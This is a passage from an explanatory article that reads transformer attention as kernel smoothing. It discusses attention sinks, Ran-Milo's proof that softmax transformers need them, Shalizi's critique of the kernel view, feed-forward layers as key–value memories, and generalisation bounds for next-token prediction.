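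If the sum-to-one rule causes sinks, dropping the rule should remove them for any kernel. Gu and colleagues tested this by training models with about 60 million parameters. For the unnormalised models, they divided the weights by their total afterwards, solely to measure the sinks.

| Weight before normalisation | Divided by the total? | Heads with a sink (%) | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
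| exp(q·k/√d), the standard kernel | yes | 18.2 | 3.73 |
| sigmoid(q·k/√d) | yes | 30.2 | 3.74 |
| sigmoid(q·k/√d) | no | 0.4 | 3.70 |
| elu(q·k/√d) + 1 | no | 0.8 | 3.69 |
| (elu(q) + 1)·(elu(k) + 1)/√d, linear attention | yes | 53.7 | 4.19 |
| q·k/√d | no | 0.0 | 3.99 |

All three normalised kernels produced sinks, including the linear one, while the three unnormalised ones produced almost none. In models with a billion parameters, switching from softmax to the unnormalised sigmoid reduced the share of heads with sinks from 45.1% to 2.5% and raised the loss slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. Gu and colleagues also gave each head an extra learned key whose value was fixed at zero. The extra key became the sink, and the sinks on the first token vanished. When they gave the extra key a large fixed value instead, the sinks moved back to the first token. The models therefore seem to need somewhere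 to put attention weight where it has little effect on the output.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax transformers need an attention sink to solve some tasks. In one such task, the model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a special trigger token and zero everywhere else. If a layer gives noticeable weight to ordinary tokens at a non-trigger position, its value matrix must map their contents to almost nothing to output zero there, but then the layer cannot output their average at the trigger. A single softmax layer with a small enough worst-case error must therefore put nearly all its weight on the start token at every non-trigger position. For deeper models, the theorem guarantees a sink only at some position in at least one layer. An unnormalised ReLU attention layer solves the task exactly with no weight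 on the start token.

The single-layer proof assumes only that the sum of the weights stays above a positive constant and that adding a key never raises the weight of an existing key. Every Nadaraya–Watson estimator with a positive kernel meets both conditions, so the kernel view does predict a sink on this task. Real heads can behave similarly. Ran-Milo cites a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token, and one in Llama 2 7B that is active on code and dormant on Wikipedia text.

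Normalisation alone does not determine which token becomes the sink or when. Gu and colleagues moved most sinks to the second token by randomising the first two tokens of each training sequence. Sinks appeared only after 1,000 to 2,000 training steps, and stronger weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, made them more common up to a point. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) offers an explanation based on training. In its simplified model, if the first token starts with the highest score for every query, gradient descent pushes all the attention weight onto it. A sink could then form without serving any purpose. This account is compatible with Ran-Milo's theorem, which concerns what a successful model must do rather than how it learns.

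Some designers build the default into the attention formula. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) describes Evan Miller's 2023 proposal to add a constant to the softmax denominator, so that the weights can sum to less than one. This shrinks the average towards zero, much as the start token in D'Angelo and colleagues' model shrinks the prediction towards equal probabilities.

### Shalizi's assessment and the learned representation

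Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, has kept an online notebook on these models since 2023, titled *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"*. He writes that he read the original transformer paper several times and could follow the mathematics, but did not understand what attention was supposed to do until he recognised it as kernel smoothing. In his view, this description avoids the misleading name "attention", since human attention is selective, whereas softmax gives some weight to every available vector, based only on similarity.

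He does not think that identifying attention with kernel smoothing explains why transformers work. He notes that machine-learning researchers promoted kernel methods for years without achieving anything comparable to large language models. They already had the averaging formula, so something else must account for at least part of the difference, and the learned representation is an obvious candidate. The GPT-J tests on film reviews support this, since the vote of GPT-J's best head was far more accurate than kernel regression on vectors from a separate sentence encoder.

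Tsai and colleagues' definition avoids this objection by including the learned query and key matrices in the kernel. But the bias and variance formulas apply to a window chosen before seeing the responses, or tuned through one or two parameters. A transformer fits whole matrices, and the token vectors they act on, to the training data.

Shalizi also notes that the data do not determine these matrices, because an invertible change to the token vectors, with a compensating change to the matrices, leaves every prediction the same. This weakens any reading of attention in terms of distance. In the earlier example with the query (1, 0) and the keys (1, 0) and (2, 0), doubling the query and halving both keys leaves the dot products, and therefore the weights, unchanged. But the distances to the two keys change from 0 and 1 to 1.5 and 1, so the second key becomes the nearest. Such a model has no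 definite closest key unless its design ties queries to keys, for instance by using one matrix for both, which leaves free only rotations and reflections, which preserve distances.

### Several heads, feed-forward layers and stored knowledge

Shalizi is unsure why several heads help. He suggests that they might form a set of basis functions, compensate for a badly chosen kernel, or simply raise the chance that one kernel is useful. In smoothing theory, estimates with different bandwidths can also be combined to cancel bias. The leading bias of a Gaussian smoother is proportional to $h^2$, so it cancels if we take 4/3 of the estimate with bandwidth $h$ and subtract 1/3 of the estimate with bandwidth $2h$. The matrix that combines the heads can learn such negative coefficients, and the layer's output then need not be an average. When Czyż fitted eight Gaussian smoothers jointly to his 150 points,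 their widths ranged from 0.08 to 210, and four of the eight coefficients were negative. He warns that this flexibility can overfit such a small dataset. His exercise does not show whether heads in language models cancel one another's bias.

The kernel view also doesn't explain how heads in successive layers combine, because it describes a single averaging step and takes the inputs to that step as given. In the induction circuit, for example, each first-layer head is a trivial smoother that copies one token, but together these heads give the second layer a kernel on whole contexts. Theorists who study many averaging steps in a row, without the other parts of a transformer, find that the tokens collapse towards one another, so the other parts must matter.

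A feed-forward network does have a formula that resembles attention. With $m$ hidden units, its output is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max(0,\,a_j\cdot x+c_j)\,u_j ,$$

where the $a_j$ are the rows of the first matrix, the $c_j$ are learned constants and the $u_j$ are the columns of the second matrix. One can read the $a_j$ as keys and the $u_j$ as values. A 2020 paper by Geva and colleagues, which Shalizi recommends, calls feed-forward layers key–value memories in its title. But these weights need not sum to one, and the keys are parameters that stay the same for every text. No sample of observations is being averaged, so results about samples that grow do not apply.

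This matters for facts that the prompt does not contain. A model asked for the capital of France cannot copy "Paris" from an earlier context, so the answer has to come from its parameters. Attention can at most move it from one position to another. Shalizi first sketches a language model that searches the training text for similar contexts and smooths over what followed them. He rejects this as a literal description because the model does not keep its training text. He finds it suggestive that Khandelwal and colleagues improved a language model in 2020 by adding a nearest-neighbour search, though he notes that later work complicates the picture. That result shows that smoothing over stored examples can help a model, but it does not explain how the parameters store facts.

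### Tokens are not independent samples

The classical rates of convergence assume independent observations of one fixed function. In text, however, each token depends on earlier ones, and the pattern to be learned changes from document to document. The theorems on in-context regression allow the function to change with each prompt, but they still assume that the examples within a prompt are independent.

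Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, drop both assumptions within a document. In their model, the probability that the next token is $w$ is proportional to

$$\exp\big(g(\text{recent tokens})\cdot\phi_1(w)+h(\text{recent tokens})\cdot\phi_2(w)\big).$$

The function $g$ represents general rules of language and is the same for every document, while $h$ represents a document's own context and is drawn anew for each one. The maps $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ turn tokens into vectors. A transformer can learn $g$ from the whole training set, but it has to estimate $h$ from the current document. The proof constructs a Nadaraya–Watson estimator of $h$ and shows that it converges even though its observations form a dependent chain, and that a transformer can approximate it.

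For $n$ training documents of length $T$ and a vocabulary of $W$ tokens, the excess error is at most of the order of

$$\frac{W}{n}+n^{-2s_1/(2s_1+D_1)}+T^{-2s_2/(2s_2+D_2)}+W^{-2s_2/(m_2-1)},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ measure the smoothness of $g$ and $h$, and $D_1$ and $D_2$ count the dimensions in which their inputs vary. If $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ produce vectors with $m_1$ and $m_2$ entries, and the two functions read the last $r_1$ and $r_2$ tokens, then $D_1=m_1r_1$ and $D_2=(m_2-1)r_2$. The second count has $m_2-1$ because the vectors from $\phi_2$ lie on a sphere. The first term is the error from learning the token vectors, the second from learning $g$, the third from estimating $h$ by smoothing, and the last from having only finitely many tokens.

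With $s_2=1$ and three-dimensional vectors, halving the third term requires a document eight times as long for two recent tokens and 64 times as long for five. Smoothing helps because it also uses data from similar tokens. Counting only exact matches would do far worse, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens has 900 million possible pairs, and a document would need about that many tokens for each pair to appear once on average.

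The result still assumes independent documents, token vectors spread almost evenly over a sphere, and a network with the lowest possible training loss. It bounds that network's error but doesn't show that the network computes a kernel average. The functions are also bounded, so no token can become extremely improbable, and Kong and colleagues stress that they do not intend the model for generating text. D'Angelo and colleagues also work with dependent tokens and rules that change with each sequence. They compare their estimator with the best possible predictor instead of proving a rate, and the best values of the estimator's parameters remain unknown.

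Both papers assume that the next token depends on a fixed number of recent ones. Shalizi's notebook describes a process that breaks this assumption. It emits zeros and ones at random, except that unbroken runs of ones always have even length. Predicting the next symbol requires only one bit of memory, which records whether the current run of ones has odd or even length so far. A smoother that matches the last $k$ symbols cannot recover that bit once the run is longer than $k$. A longer window makes this failure rarer but does not eliminate it. Shalizi writes that he does not know what this implies in practice.
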